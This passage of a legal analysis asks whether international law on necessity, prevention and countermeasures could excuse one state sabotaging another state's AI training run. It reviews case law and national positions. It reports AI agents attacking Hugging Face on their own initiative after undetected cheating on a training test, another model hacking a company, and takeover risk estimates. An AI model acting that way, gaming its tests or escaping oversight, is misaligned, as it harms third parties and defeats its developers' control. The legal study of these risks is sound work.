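The second disagreement shows that the outcome depends heavily on how a tribunal describes the act. A single decree is almost never the only possible response to a crisis, but some kind of rescue programme may be. The choice of arbitrators does not fully explain the results either, since one member of the *CMS* tribunal also sat in *LG&E*, and another *LG&E* arbitrator later sat in *Enron*.

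Argentina raised two defences, which complicates the comparison. Besides the customary plea of necessity, it relied on Article XI of the treaty, which allows measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. If Article XI applies, the state has not breached the treaty and does not need Article 25. The *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals largely treated the two defences as one and read the strict customary conditions into Article XI. The *LG&E* tribunal relied mainly on Article XI and used Article 25 to support its conclusion.

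In *Continental Casualty* (2008), the clearest departure, the tribunal decided the case under Article XI and took its test for a "necessary" measure from international trade law, under which a measure is not necessary if a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Argentina defeated almost the whole claim, but it did so under a treaty exception, so the case offers State A little guidance on the customary plea. State A has no such exception unless a treaty with the injured state provides one.

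ICSID committees then reviewed several of the awards. They can annul an award on a few grounds, including a manifest excess of powers, but cannot correct ordinary mistakes of law. In 2007 the *CMS* committee criticised the tribunal for confusing the clause with the customary rule, but left that part of the award standing. Alvarez-Jiménez, in *The interpretation of necessity clauses in bilateral investment treaties*, reports that the *Sempra* committee also distinguished the clause from the customary rule. It annulled the award in 2010 because the tribunal had not applied Article XI. A month later the *Enron* committee annulled the necessity findings because, in its view, the tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion about alternatives without first deciding what "only way" meant in law. Neither committee held that Argentina's plea should have succeeded. The *Continental Casualty* award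 survived review.

### Is "only way" too strict?

Paddeu and Waibel draw two lessons from these cases. A large crisis usually requires several measures at once, so no single measure can be the only way to respond, and a tribunal that examines one in isolation has practically decided against the state already. Tribunals also judge years later, when someone who knows how the crisis ended can nearly always find an option that the government missed. Paddeu and Waibel argue that a court should consider only what the state could reasonably have known, and which options it really had, when it acted.

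Some critics argue that in many situations of real uncertainty, a state cannot obtain the required proof of a grave and imminent peril. *Necessity 20 Years On* concludes that the plea has not done much to release states from their obligations in emergencies, and that they have begun to write exceptions into their investment treaties instead. *On the Necessity of Necessity Measures* argues that arbitrators may not know enough economics to second-guess a government's choices in a crisis, yet most of the tribunals in the Argentine cases asserted rather casually that Argentina had alternatives.

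Sloane worries less that Article 25 is too strict than that its broad terms invite governments to excuse themselves. Loosening the "only way" condition would make that problem worse. For example, the legal scholar Martins Paparinskis has suggested that the law may come to ask instead whether a state used "reasonable means". State A could then argue that sabotage was a sensible response to its fears without proving that diplomacy or better defences at home would have failed.

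Lahmann doubts that such a change would be wise, and denies that cyber emergencies need it. In his example, malware threatens to burst a Norwegian gas pipeline, and investigators trace it to a server near Moscow. The danger has one identifiable source and Norway has only a few ways to stop it, so the objection about complex crises carries little weight, although a court should still avoid judging with hindsight. Lahmann proposes that states prepare emergency plans. Under such a plan, a state would start with defensive steps at home, such as disconnecting a network or restoring a backup, and would normally notify the other state before interfering with its systems. A state that had followed its plan openly would deserve the benefit of the doubt, even if it later turned out that a milder step would have been enough.

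His reply is convincing for an attack that is already under way, but less so for a rival's long-term AI programme, which has many causes and could prompt many responses. The difficulty that Paddeu and Waibel describe remains for such a programme, and under the law as courts have applied it, that difficulty counts against the state pleading necessity.

The table omits the fur seals, the *Torrey Canyon* and the *Estai*, because it is doubtful that any state pleaded necessity in those incidents.

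| Plea | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal's seizure of British property (1832) | Accepted in advice to the British government | Threat to the state's existence |
| *Caroline* (1837) | Principle agreed, application left open | Whether the need was overwhelming |
| Ottoman war debt (1912) | Rejected | No threat to the state's existence |
| *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) | Rejected | Uncertain peril, other means, contribution |
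| *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999) | Rejected | Other means |
| Wall opinion (2004) | Rejected | Other means |
| *CMS* (2005) | Rejected; reasoning criticised on review | Insufficient peril, other means, contribution |
| *LG&E* (2006) | Accepted for a limited period | Treaty clause, supported by Article 25 |
| *Enron* (2007) | Rejected; necessity findings annulled in 2010 | Other means, contribution |
| *Sempra* (2007) | Rejected; award annulled in 2010 | Other means, contribution |
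| *Continental Casualty* (2008) | Accepted for most of the claim | Treaty clause alone |
| Madagascar (2020) | Rejected | Other means |

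## Could necessity excuse sabotaging a training run?

Necessity would probably not excuse State A's sabotage. State A fears both that State B's company will lose control of the finished model and that State B will keep control and gain lasting dominance. The plea is much stronger for the first fear. The difference matters under Article 25 because a model that escapes endangers everyone, including State B, whereas a model that obeys its makers endangers only State B's rivals.

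### State A's best case

State A's lawyers would first invoke the survival of its population, which is an essential interest on any definition, including the old one that allowed the plea only when a state's existence was at stake. Article 25 also covers the essential interests of the international community as a whole, so State A could say that it acted for everyone, including State B's citizens.

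To show that the peril is imminent, State A's lawyers would cite the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment, which accepts that a distant harm can be imminent if it is certain enough. They would add that a state may act when its last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass, an argument some governments developed for self-defence. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) accepts similar reasoning for necessity. It argues that a state may be entitled to act against a planned cyber operation, however far off, if it has reliable intelligence that the operation will seriously harm an essential interest and reasonable grounds to believe that no later chance will come. State A would say that its last chance falls before day 100, since people can copy a finished model and the model itself may escape.

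State A would argue that no lawful step could have stopped the run in the remaining 40 days. It would point out that the operation hurt nobody and that even version 2 cost only $201.6 million in computing time. It would add, if true, that it has no comparable project of its own. Even if the company's research is lawful, that does not defeat a plea of necessity.

### The interests behind the two fears

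Arimatsu and Schmitt apply an objective test of whether an interest is essential, based on the country's circumstances, so a government can't make an interest essential by calling it so. For example, a port may be essential to a state that imports most of its food by sea, but not to one that brings it in by road. Christian Schaller of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs suggests in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (2017) that essential interests could include a state's territorial integrity, political independence, constitutional order, public security and natural environment. He also reports Sarah Heathcote's view that the international community must broadly agree that an interest is essential.

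A loss of control would threaten several of these interests at once. In the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI risk, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people can't stop them. This would end the political independence of every state, even if nobody died. No government could easily deny having an essential interest in preventing it.

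Necessity is harder to plead against the threat of dominance, because the law protects State A's interest in its independence but does not guarantee that it will remain as powerful as State B. If relative decline were enough, a state could plead necessity against a rival's economic growth. State A would have to show that State B was likely to use the model against it, for example to disable State A's defences or dictate its policies.

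Evidence that people fear a rival's dominance is easy to find. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes a post on the Chinese network WeChat, purportedly by an engineer at the AI company DeepSeek. The post compares the American company Anthropic creating superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. On the American side, Donald Trump has said that only China would win from a slowdown. Neither statement is evidence of what the rival would do with its advantage.

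The kind of uncertainty also differs. Schaller discusses an argument by legal scholar Caroline Foster that courts should interpret imminence more generously when the uncertainty is scientific than when the harm depends on what somebody decides to do next. Whether people can control a model is largely a scientific question, but whether State B would use an obedient model against State A depends on its leaders, who may not have decided yet. The distinction isn't perfect, since the company must also decide whether to finish and release the model. But the company could release a dangerous model by mistake, while coercion by State B would almost certainly be deliberate.

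### What a tribunal would know about the danger

State A's most concrete evidence is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to Hindustan Times, the agents were poorly monitored and attacked on their own initiative, apparently in part because they had earlier cheated on a test in training without being caught. AI systems from several laboratories have attacked third parties, and Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a model. OpenAI's agents knew what they were doing, unlike an Anthropic model that hacked another company while wrongly believing it was in a simulation.

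State A could cite these incidents to show that developers already lose control of their systems. The published introduction to Christiano's lectures partly supports this argument, saying that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But it adds that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely, and State B would rely on that difference. A tribunal could accept that developers have temporarily lost control of AI agents and still have no example of a system that people were unable to stop.

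For the larger danger, State A would need expert opinion, and the experts disagree widely:

- Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He puts it at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and hopes that they will not.
- Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's AI systems safe, puts the chance of human extinction at more than one in ten within a decade.
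- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would inevitably lead to doom.
- Some sceptics regard such warnings as marketing. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks that laboratories asking for government intervention want protection from competition.

A tribunal couldn't average these views, because takeover and extinction are different events, the estimates cover different periods, and Christiano's 50% estimate assumes a pace of development that may not occur. He also says that he knows of no quantitative model or set of comparable past events that could give a figure, and that one person might say 10% and another 90%. This uncertainty would hurt State A's case, because it must establish the peril objectively. Only the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares comes close to describing a harm that is "certain and inevitable",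 the phrase used in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment. To accept it, a tribunal would have to prefer it to the estimates of other researchers who are also alarmed.

These opinions concern AI development in general, whereas State A disrupted one run. If ten similar projects contributed equally to a total risk of 10%, stopping one would reduce that risk by about one percentage point, or less if the others sped up. State A would have a stronger case with evidence about State B's model itself, such as test results showing that an earlier version had repeatedly tried to evade its operators.

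### Eighty million expected deaths

Suppose State A's analysts believe that the model has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A policymaker who weighs harms by their probability might accept great sacrifices to prevent that. But expected value is not the test under Article 25. A harm with a 1% chance of happening is neither certain nor inevitable. It isn't even likely, as Schaller requires it to be, and as Arimatsu and Schmitt do too. If the size of a harm could make up for any lack of probability, a state could plead necessity for sabotaging another state's nuclear weapons or virus laboratories at almost any time.

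State A might try to avoid this result by combining two ideas. In a statement collected in CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, Germany says that the more important an interest is to the basic functioning of a state, the less grave the peril needs to be. Arimatsu and Schmitt think that gravity includes the likelihood of the harm as well as its severity. Together, these ideas might allow weaker evidence when human survival is at stake. However, Germany did not mention probability, and Schaller takes gravity to mean only the scale and effects of the expected harm. None of the governments in the collection has said that extreme stakes can excuse weak evidence.

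The calculation is also incomplete because it omits the effects of the sabotage. In an invented example, sabotage that reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9% would prevent eight million expected deaths, but if it also created a 1% chance of a war that killed a billion people, it would cause ten million. State A could not rely on expected deaths without estimating both effects.

One could reply, on precautionary grounds, that a state will act too late if it waits for certainty about an irreversible catastrophe. Foster made this argument about the environment, where damage may take decades to appear but become irreversible long before that. She would treat a peril as imminent once a state can reasonably conclude, from all the available scientific knowledge, that it must take preventive action. Existing law partly supports this approach, because it tolerates some uncertainty about the future.

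This reply helps State A if it knows something alarming about the run. If tests had shown that the model was escaping from its restrictions, and the company planned to continue anyway, State A would have to prove that the danger was real, but not that a catastrophe would follow. An analyst's sincere guess of 1% does not prove that the danger is real.

Schaller rejects a looser test of imminence for cyber incidents because he thinks it could seriously increase the risk of escalation. He is equally wary of the "last window" argument, which lets a government claim that it had to act early even when the harm is far in the future, and he doubts that it reflects customary law on necessity. The Tallinn Manual's experts accept the argument, but their example involves reliable intelligence that a group is going to launch a damaging cyber operation. State A instead fears that State B's company will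 lose control of its own model, which the company neither plans nor wants.

Precaution also applies to the sabotage itself. In version 2, the company might keep training and testing a model without knowing that State A had damaged it. If State A fears unpredictable AI, it would have to explain why the damaged model was not more dangerous than the original.

### The alternatives to sabotage

Most pleas of necessity in court have failed because the state had other options. In *Plea of Necessity*, Spáčil (2022) expects most pleas in cyber cases to fail for the same reason. His example is SolarWinds, a Russian operation discovered in 2020. The United States could not have pleaded necessity for acting directly against Russia, because it could take defensive measures on its own territory.

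State A would have to explain why none of the following was enough:

- **A warning.** State A could tell State B, State C and the company what it knows. It might reveal its intelligence sources by doing so, but that cost would not excuse a breach. Lahmann would normally let a state skip this step only if it would be futile or counterproductive. A warning about a loss of control is more likely to work than a complaint about dominance, since the company doesn't want its model to escape either.
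- **Action by State C.** The data centre is in State C, which may be able to inspect it or suspend the run under its own law. Arimatsu and Schmitt consider the plea unavailable when the state from whose territory a hostile operation comes is willing and able to stop it. The same reasoning should apply here, and State A would find this alternative especially hard to dismiss.
- **Negotiation.** Hindustan Times calls the negotiations between the United States and China on AI fraught, because the two countries mistrust each other. Forty days is too short to negotiate a treaty, but long enough to request a pause or a joint inspection.
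- **Export controls.** These could slow State B's future projects, provided that they are lawful. They would do little about a run whose chips are already installed.
- **The Security Council.** Spáčil includes it among the lawful options. If State B were a permanent member, it could veto any resolution against itself.
- **Defence at home.** State A could strengthen its networks and prepare for an emergency. This might reduce the advantage that State B gained from an obedient model. State A would say that no defence could stop a superintelligence that had escaped, but it would have to prove that as well.

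State A's best reply is that an alternative must actually work. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts denied the plea only where a lawful alternative was feasible, and the Czech Republic refers to the absence of any other "real possibility". The Security Council is a weak alternative if State B can block it. But the same majority thought that a threatened state must accept a lawful offer of assistance, while a minority thought that it need only consider its own capabilities.

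A tribunal might ask why State A waited until day 60, when governments had known about the AI race for years. On Paddeu and Waibel's approach, State A's earlier inaction would not count against it here, but it could count when the tribunal considers whether State A contributed to the emergency.

### What a delay achieves

Even if every alternative failed, the sabotage would have to protect the interest. In version 1, the run finishes on day 110 instead of day 100. In version 2, if the company discovers the damage immediately and starts again, the new run finishes on day 160. In both versions the company can still build the model, and the danger State A described to the tribunal returns.

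Arimatsu and Schmitt do not require certainty that the operation will succeed, because that would make the plea useless in practice. But they think a mere prospect of success is not enough, and would ask what a reasonable state would have done in the same circumstances. A reasonable state might not break the law to gain ten extra days if it had no plan for using them.

A delay would be easier to defend if State A needed it for a specific purpose. Suppose a court in State C is due to decide on day 105 whether to halt the run, and the company refuses to wait. A ten-day stoppage would prevent the company from finishing before the court rules. State A could then call version 1 a temporary measure that kept a lawful solution possible. It could hardly defend version 2 on the same basis, because version 2 would have destroyed 60 days of work when State A needed only a few days' delay.

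The test can be awkward to apply to the choice between Versions 1 and 2. Arimatsu and Schmitt would require State A to choose, from options about equally likely to succeed, the one that does least harm to other states. Version 1 does far less harm overall, but it takes computing time from tenants who have nothing to do with the danger. Version 2 doesn't affect the tenants but harms State B's company far more. Spáčil treats proportionality as a separate condition, so even the only possible kind of operation must not cause worse effects than the emergency requires.

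To stop State B from ever finishing a model, State A would have to interrupt every run. If each run lasts 100 days, that means more than three operations a year against each project. Necessity suspends an obligation for a short time, and Spáčil quotes an earlier International Law Commission commentary under which the conduct becomes wrongful once the peril has passed. If State A replied that this peril never passes, it would be claiming a permanent exemption from the rules, which is hard to reconcile with a plea meant for exceptional cases. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction has the same problem, because it makes the readiness to sabotage a standing policy.

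### State B's essential interests

Necessity cannot excuse sabotage that seriously impairs an essential interest of a state whose rights it violates. Those states would be State C, if the operation violated its sovereignty, and State B, if it was prohibited intervention. The company's loss alone would not threaten an essential interest of State B. The sabotage probably would not threaten an essential interest of State C either, unless its hospitals or emergency services depended on the data centre.

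State A's argument about dominance creates a more serious problem. State A must claim that the model is important enough to decide the future balance of power. State B can then reply that the model is essential to its own security, and that State A, by stressing the model's importance, has admitted how much harm the sabotage does.

Scholars disagree about what follows:

- Arimatsu and Schmitt treat serious harm to another state's essential interest as an absolute bar, even if the danger to the acting state is far greater. They would resolve doubts about the seriousness of the harm in favour of the affected state.
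- Spáčil prefers to compare the interests, so that a state could protect one of substantially higher value at the expense of another.
- Schaller doubts that the condition has a sound basis in state practice at all, although the Tallinn Manual includes it.

On the strict view, State A's plea would fail if State A argued that the model would give State B dominance and the tribunal accepted that description. If the tribunal instead weighed the two states' interests against each other, the plea could succeed, but State A would have to show that its own independence was in danger and that State B was losing only an advantage.

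Most of this difficulty disappears if the threat is a loss of control over the model. State B has no essential interest in a model that escapes its control, and sabotage that prevented the escape would protect State B's people too. State B could object that it is not the less imperilled state that Manton describes, but it would then have to admit that the danger was real.

### If State A is racing too

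A state that has contributed substantially to an emergency can't plead necessity. If State A's own companies were training similar models, State B could argue that competition from them had pushed its company to hurry and neglect safety. Hindustan Times reports a related argument about the industry from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a slower pace would let laboratories devote more resources to operating carefully. He comes close to admitting that the hacking incidents of summer 2026 were avoidable errors.

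The result would depend on State A's part in the race. A country with one small laboratory adds little pressure, but if a country's companies lead the field and its government urges them to win, its contribution is hard to dismiss as incidental. State A would also have to explain why a model that is an intolerable danger in State B is a national priority at home. It might say that its own laboratories are more careful, but it would need evidence. If the harm State A fears is State B's dominance, a tribunal could suspect that State A simply wanted to win.

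Paddeu and Waibel would require fault as well as a causal contribution. That would protect a government that had regulated its companies responsibly, but probably not one that knew the dangers and subsidised the race anyway. State A's answer would be strongest if it had already stopped its own comparable runs and offered to let others verify this.

The Tallinn Manual's experts and Spáčil do not think a state loses the plea of necessity merely because it failed to protect its networks. Lahmann would count such a failure as one factor, since governments have repeatedly accepted that they should maintain basic cybersecurity. Poor security could matter if State B's company had copied a model from State A. Anthropic has accused some Chinese laboratories of secretly passing their users' queries to its models to copy the answers.

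### Article 26 and minor uses of force

Article 26 bars a plea of necessity for breaches of peremptory norms, but it would not stop State A from pleading necessity for a violation of State C's sovereignty. Norway expressly accepts that a state may sometimes violate a third country's sovereignty out of necessity. Article 26 would matter if a court decided that the sabotage was a use of force, as it might if State B's armed forces had commissioned the model.

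Schaller considers the prohibition of force peremptory and concludes that any exception must come from the primary rules on force, such as the right of self-defence or the powers of the Security Council. Spáčil agrees, and is surprised that lawyers still discuss the question when the International Law Commission so clearly excluded the use of force.

Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory. They reason that a peremptory norm allows no exceptions, yet states may lawfully use force in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation or with the consent of the state concerned. On their view, Article 26 would not prevent a state from pleading necessity for a minor use of force that falls short of aggression. Schaller's reading suggests an answer to their argument, because if self-defence is part of the rule on force, the rule can be peremptory and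 still permit self-defence.

The Tallinn Manual's experts also disagreed about whether necessity can justify force. Some thought that only self-defence or Security Council authorisation could do so, and that force by definition harms an essential interest of the state that suffers it. Others would allow force on grounds of necessity in limited circumstances, because a state facing a grave cyber operation might otherwise have no lawful way to stop it. They had in mind operations that permanently stop a system from working without destroying anything, which might count as force.

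Even if Arimatsu and Schmitt are right about Article 26, State A would still have to answer the Commission's separate view that Article 25 does not govern the use of force. State A's safest position is therefore that the sabotage was not a use of force. Version 1 supports that position better than version 2 in one respect, because the run resumes undamaged in version 1 but the work is permanently lost in version 2.

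### How far the national positions reach

In September 2025, CCDCOE's collection contained positions on necessity in cyberspace from eight governments (the seven that Lahmann counted and the Czech Republic), but none from the United States or China.

| Government | Position on necessity | Consequence for State A |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Available against a serious and imminent cyberattack below the threshold of armed attack, if the response stays peaceful | Refers to an attack, and a training run is not one |
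| Netherlands (2019) | The threatened damage need not be physical, but it must be imminent and objectively verifiable | Predictions without verifiable evidence are not enough |
| Germany (2021) | A state may act before it knows the full damage or the origin of the threat | State A must not assume too quickly that an essential interest is at stake |
| Japan (2021) | Available if the conditions of Article 25 are met | No special rule for or against AI |
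| Norway (2021) | The peril may be "cyber in nature or not" | Research is not excluded as a source of danger |
| Switzerland (2021) | Narrow exceptions may also apply to cyber operations | No special rule for or against AI |
| Sweden (2022) | Applies in cyberspace, but only rarely | State A must show that its case is exceptional |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Available evidence must clearly establish the peril, but damage need not be physical or fully assessed | Some uncertainty is acceptable |

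These governments were mainly concerned with hostile cyber operations. The Netherlands gives the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as examples of essential services, and mentions the loss of virtually the entire internet as a possible emergency. Norway's example is closer to the invented case because it involves computers in a third country. But somebody is using those computers for a wrongful cyber operation, whereas the data centre in State C is hosting a commercial project that may be lawful.

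The national positions could still extend to research. Necessity has never required a hostile act, and Schaller notes that a natural disaster can give rise to it. Hungary's plea concerned a dam it had agreed to help build. If a dangerous experiment abroad were about to release a deadly disease, it would be strange to deny the plea because the scientists meant no harm. State A can therefore rely on the general rule, but it cannot cite the national positions as evidence that governments already accept that the rule applies to AI training.

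Research differs from an attack in progress mainly in the evidence available. A government that watches malware shut down its power stations can see the harm and has some idea of what would stop it, whereas State A would be acting on a prediction about an unfinished model. There is also little state practice to draw on, since Spáčil found in 2022 that no state had yet invoked necessity for a cyber operation. A government that accepted State A's argument would also give its rivals a reason to sabotage its own laboratories.

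Scholars draw different lessons from the law's uncertainty. Arimatsu and Schmitt see necessity as a neglected option, and often a more defensible basis than self-defence or countermeasures for responding to serious cyber operations. Schaller thinks governments could easily use it as a pretext for interfering with foreign computers. He wants them to agree on procedures for cyber emergencies, starting with a political code of conduct if a treaty proves too difficult.

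His model is the 1969 treaty that followed the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill. It requires a state to assess whether its measures are necessary and proportionate, to consult other affected states and to notify them of its actions. It also provides for compensation and a way to settle disputes. State A could not follow such a procedure and keep its operation secret.

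## Does building dangerous AI break any obligation to other states?

A countermeasure, unlike a plea of necessity, depends on an earlier wrong by the other state. Building powerful AI is probably not a wrong in itself. State A has a better argument if the other state's government knew that a company under its authority was running a dangerous project and failed to supervise it.

Fear of dominance gives State A almost no basis for claiming that State B has breached an obligation. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. If State B may build more missiles than its rivals, it may presumably also train a better model. Threatening another state with the finished model could be unlawful, but Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, conclude that AI research is usually not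 a prohibited intervention.

### Treaties and political promises

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI model may be. The closest is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not require a licence to train a model, but Article 16 requires parties to consider whether to ban certain uses.

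Article 3 leaves out most of what worries State A:

- **Private companies.** A party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies it need only "address risks and impacts", and it may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the main obligations to private companies as well, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".
- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though they must still comply with international law. National defence is outside the convention altogether. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national-security clause as a blanket exemption.
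- **Research.** The convention does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption matters most in the invented case, because the model is unfinished on day 60. State A could rely on the exception for testing and cite the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. But it would need evidence that State B's company was testing this model in a dangerous way.

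The convention is not yet in force either. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, according to the law article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The United States has signed, but China has not. Signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it, but research that the treaty exempts can hardly do that.

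The White House accord of 29 September 2026 comes closer to State A's concern about control. Donald Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the companies promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are to check those controls. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable but leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

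No foreign government is a party to the accord. A state can bind itself by a public promise, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 after France announced an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. But the state must intend to be bound, and when signatories call a document voluntary, that suggests they did not intend to be.

The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. An agreement to talk does not limit what either country may build. But the channel could matter as evidence, because a government that received a warning through it could not later claim ignorance.

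### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Without a treaty, State A would have to rely on the customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states. In the classic case, *Trail Smelter*, sulphur dioxide from a private company's smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, and it imposed controls on the smelter. However, Canada had already agreed to arbitrate over compensation. The tribunal also required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury, and State A has not yet been injured.

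In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice applied the broader rule that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

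The court inferred Albania's knowledge partly from the close watch Albania kept on its coast. State A could make the same argument about a government that follows its AI industry closely. The rest of the judgment is less helpful to State A. Britain later swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence, and the court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty.

*Pulp Mills* (2010) explains what the duty involves. Argentina objected to two mills that Uruguay had authorised beside the river the two states share. The court held that a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including against private operators. A state must also assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border.

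The International Law Commission had set out similar steps in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Under the articles, a government should authorise a hazardous activity in advance, assess the risk, notify the states likely to be harmed and consult them about precautions. It may withhold information vital to its national security, an exception that an AI power would probably use often.

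Under these articles, a risk includes "a low probability of causing disastrous harm". This helps State A a good deal, because even a 1% chance of human extinction, too low for a plea of necessity, could oblige a government to assess a project and consult its neighbours. A properly informed observer must still have been able to foresee the risk, so an intelligence analyst's guess would not be enough.

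### From fumes to software

The prevention articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from a state's economic and monetary policies. In its commentary, it gives the example of a weapons stockpile. An accidental explosion would be a physical consequence of storing the weapons, but a government firing them in a war would not.

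The same distinction applies to State A's two fears. If State B uses an obedient model to dominate its rivals, its leaders' decision causes the harm, as it would if they fired the weapons. A model that escapes its makers and disables a foreign power station is more like the accidental explosion. State B could reply that the harm would come from the model's behaviour, not from any physical property of the data centre. The Commission did not have such a case in mind.

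*Corfu Channel* does not require physical pollution, so it is easier to apply to computers. Yet governments disagree about whether its rule binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations. In 2021, the United States and the United Kingdom said they had not seen enough state practice to establish such a duty. If State A were the United States, it would have to accuse its rival of breaking a rule whose existence it doubts.

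The International Court of Justice extended the duty of prevention to a global risk in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, even though many private sources in every country contribute to that harm. A government can breach this duty by failing to regulate companies' emissions or by subsidising fossil fuels. State A could argue that a government also breaches the duty of prevention by subsidising a reckless AI laboratory.

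The comparison has limits. The court interpreted decades of environmental treaties as well as customary law, and it relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main findings governments approve line by line. Researchers have no comparable agreement on the risk of losing control of AI. An advisory opinion is also not binding, though courts and governments give it great weight.

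Intent is less of an obstacle. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that responsibility for AI should depend on causation and reasonable foreseeability, because nobody may be able to reconstruct why an opaque system acted as it did. He would hold a state responsible for the predictable results of deploying an AI system without adequate testing or supervision. He is writing about states' own cyber operations, so his argument would not make State B responsible for everything its companies do. But it suggests that a tribunal could judge a government's supervision by asking what risks the government should have foreseen.

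The answer would change as evidence of the danger accumulated. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that precautions once considered diligent enough may become inadequate in light of new knowledge, and that riskier activities require greater care. In 2023, a government that had never heard of an AI agent attacking outsiders might reasonably have left its laboratories alone, but it would find that harder to defend after the summer of 2026.

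### Breach before any harm

State A acts before the model has hurt anyone, so it must point to an obligation that a government can breach without causing harm. Some duties of prevention do not qualify. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a state that must prevent a particular event breaches its obligation when the event occurs. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. It held that a state must act as soon as it learns of a serious risk of genocide, but is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place.

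A state can breach a duty to take specific precautions before any harm occurs. In *Pulp Mills*, the court found that Uruguay had broken a river treaty by authorising the mills before informing a joint commission, although Argentina had not proved that the mills caused harmful pollution. In 2015 the court held that Costa Rica had breached customary law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing the road's effect on Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua failed to prove significant damage.

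State A should therefore complain that nobody assessed the training run, rather than that State B failed to prevent a disaster that has not happened. This complaint is easier to prove, but it justifies less in response. Under the Commission's commentary, an activity does not become unlawful merely because a government neglected its duties of prevention. The court likewise refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill that was already operating. State B could therefore commission a proper assessment on day 61 while the company kept training.

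The prevention articles give State A a more direct way to seek a pause. A state with reasonable grounds to fear harm can ask for an assessment and, if the other government disagrees, for consultations. During these it can request precautions and, where appropriate, a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period. Customary law probably does not yet require a government to agree to a suspension. But if State B refused even to discuss a well-documented danger, State A's accusation would be more persuasive.

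### Human rights and risks to everyone

Governments must also protect the right to life against some private dangers. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The court held that a state must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, and that Turkey had violated the right to life. The same reasoning could apply if State B's officials had test results showing that a model was likely to kill people.

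State A would find it hard to rely on human rights treaties because most of the people it wants to protect live outside State B. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2018 that states must regulate corporate activities that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life abroad. Its comments are not binding, and the United States rejects this broad reading. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other states over their greenhouse-gas emissions.

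State A might go further and argue that a danger to all humanity creates a duty to all states. International law recognises obligations to the international community as a whole, known as *erga omnes* obligations. In 1970 the International Court of Justice gave the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery as examples, and in its climate opinion it added the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate.

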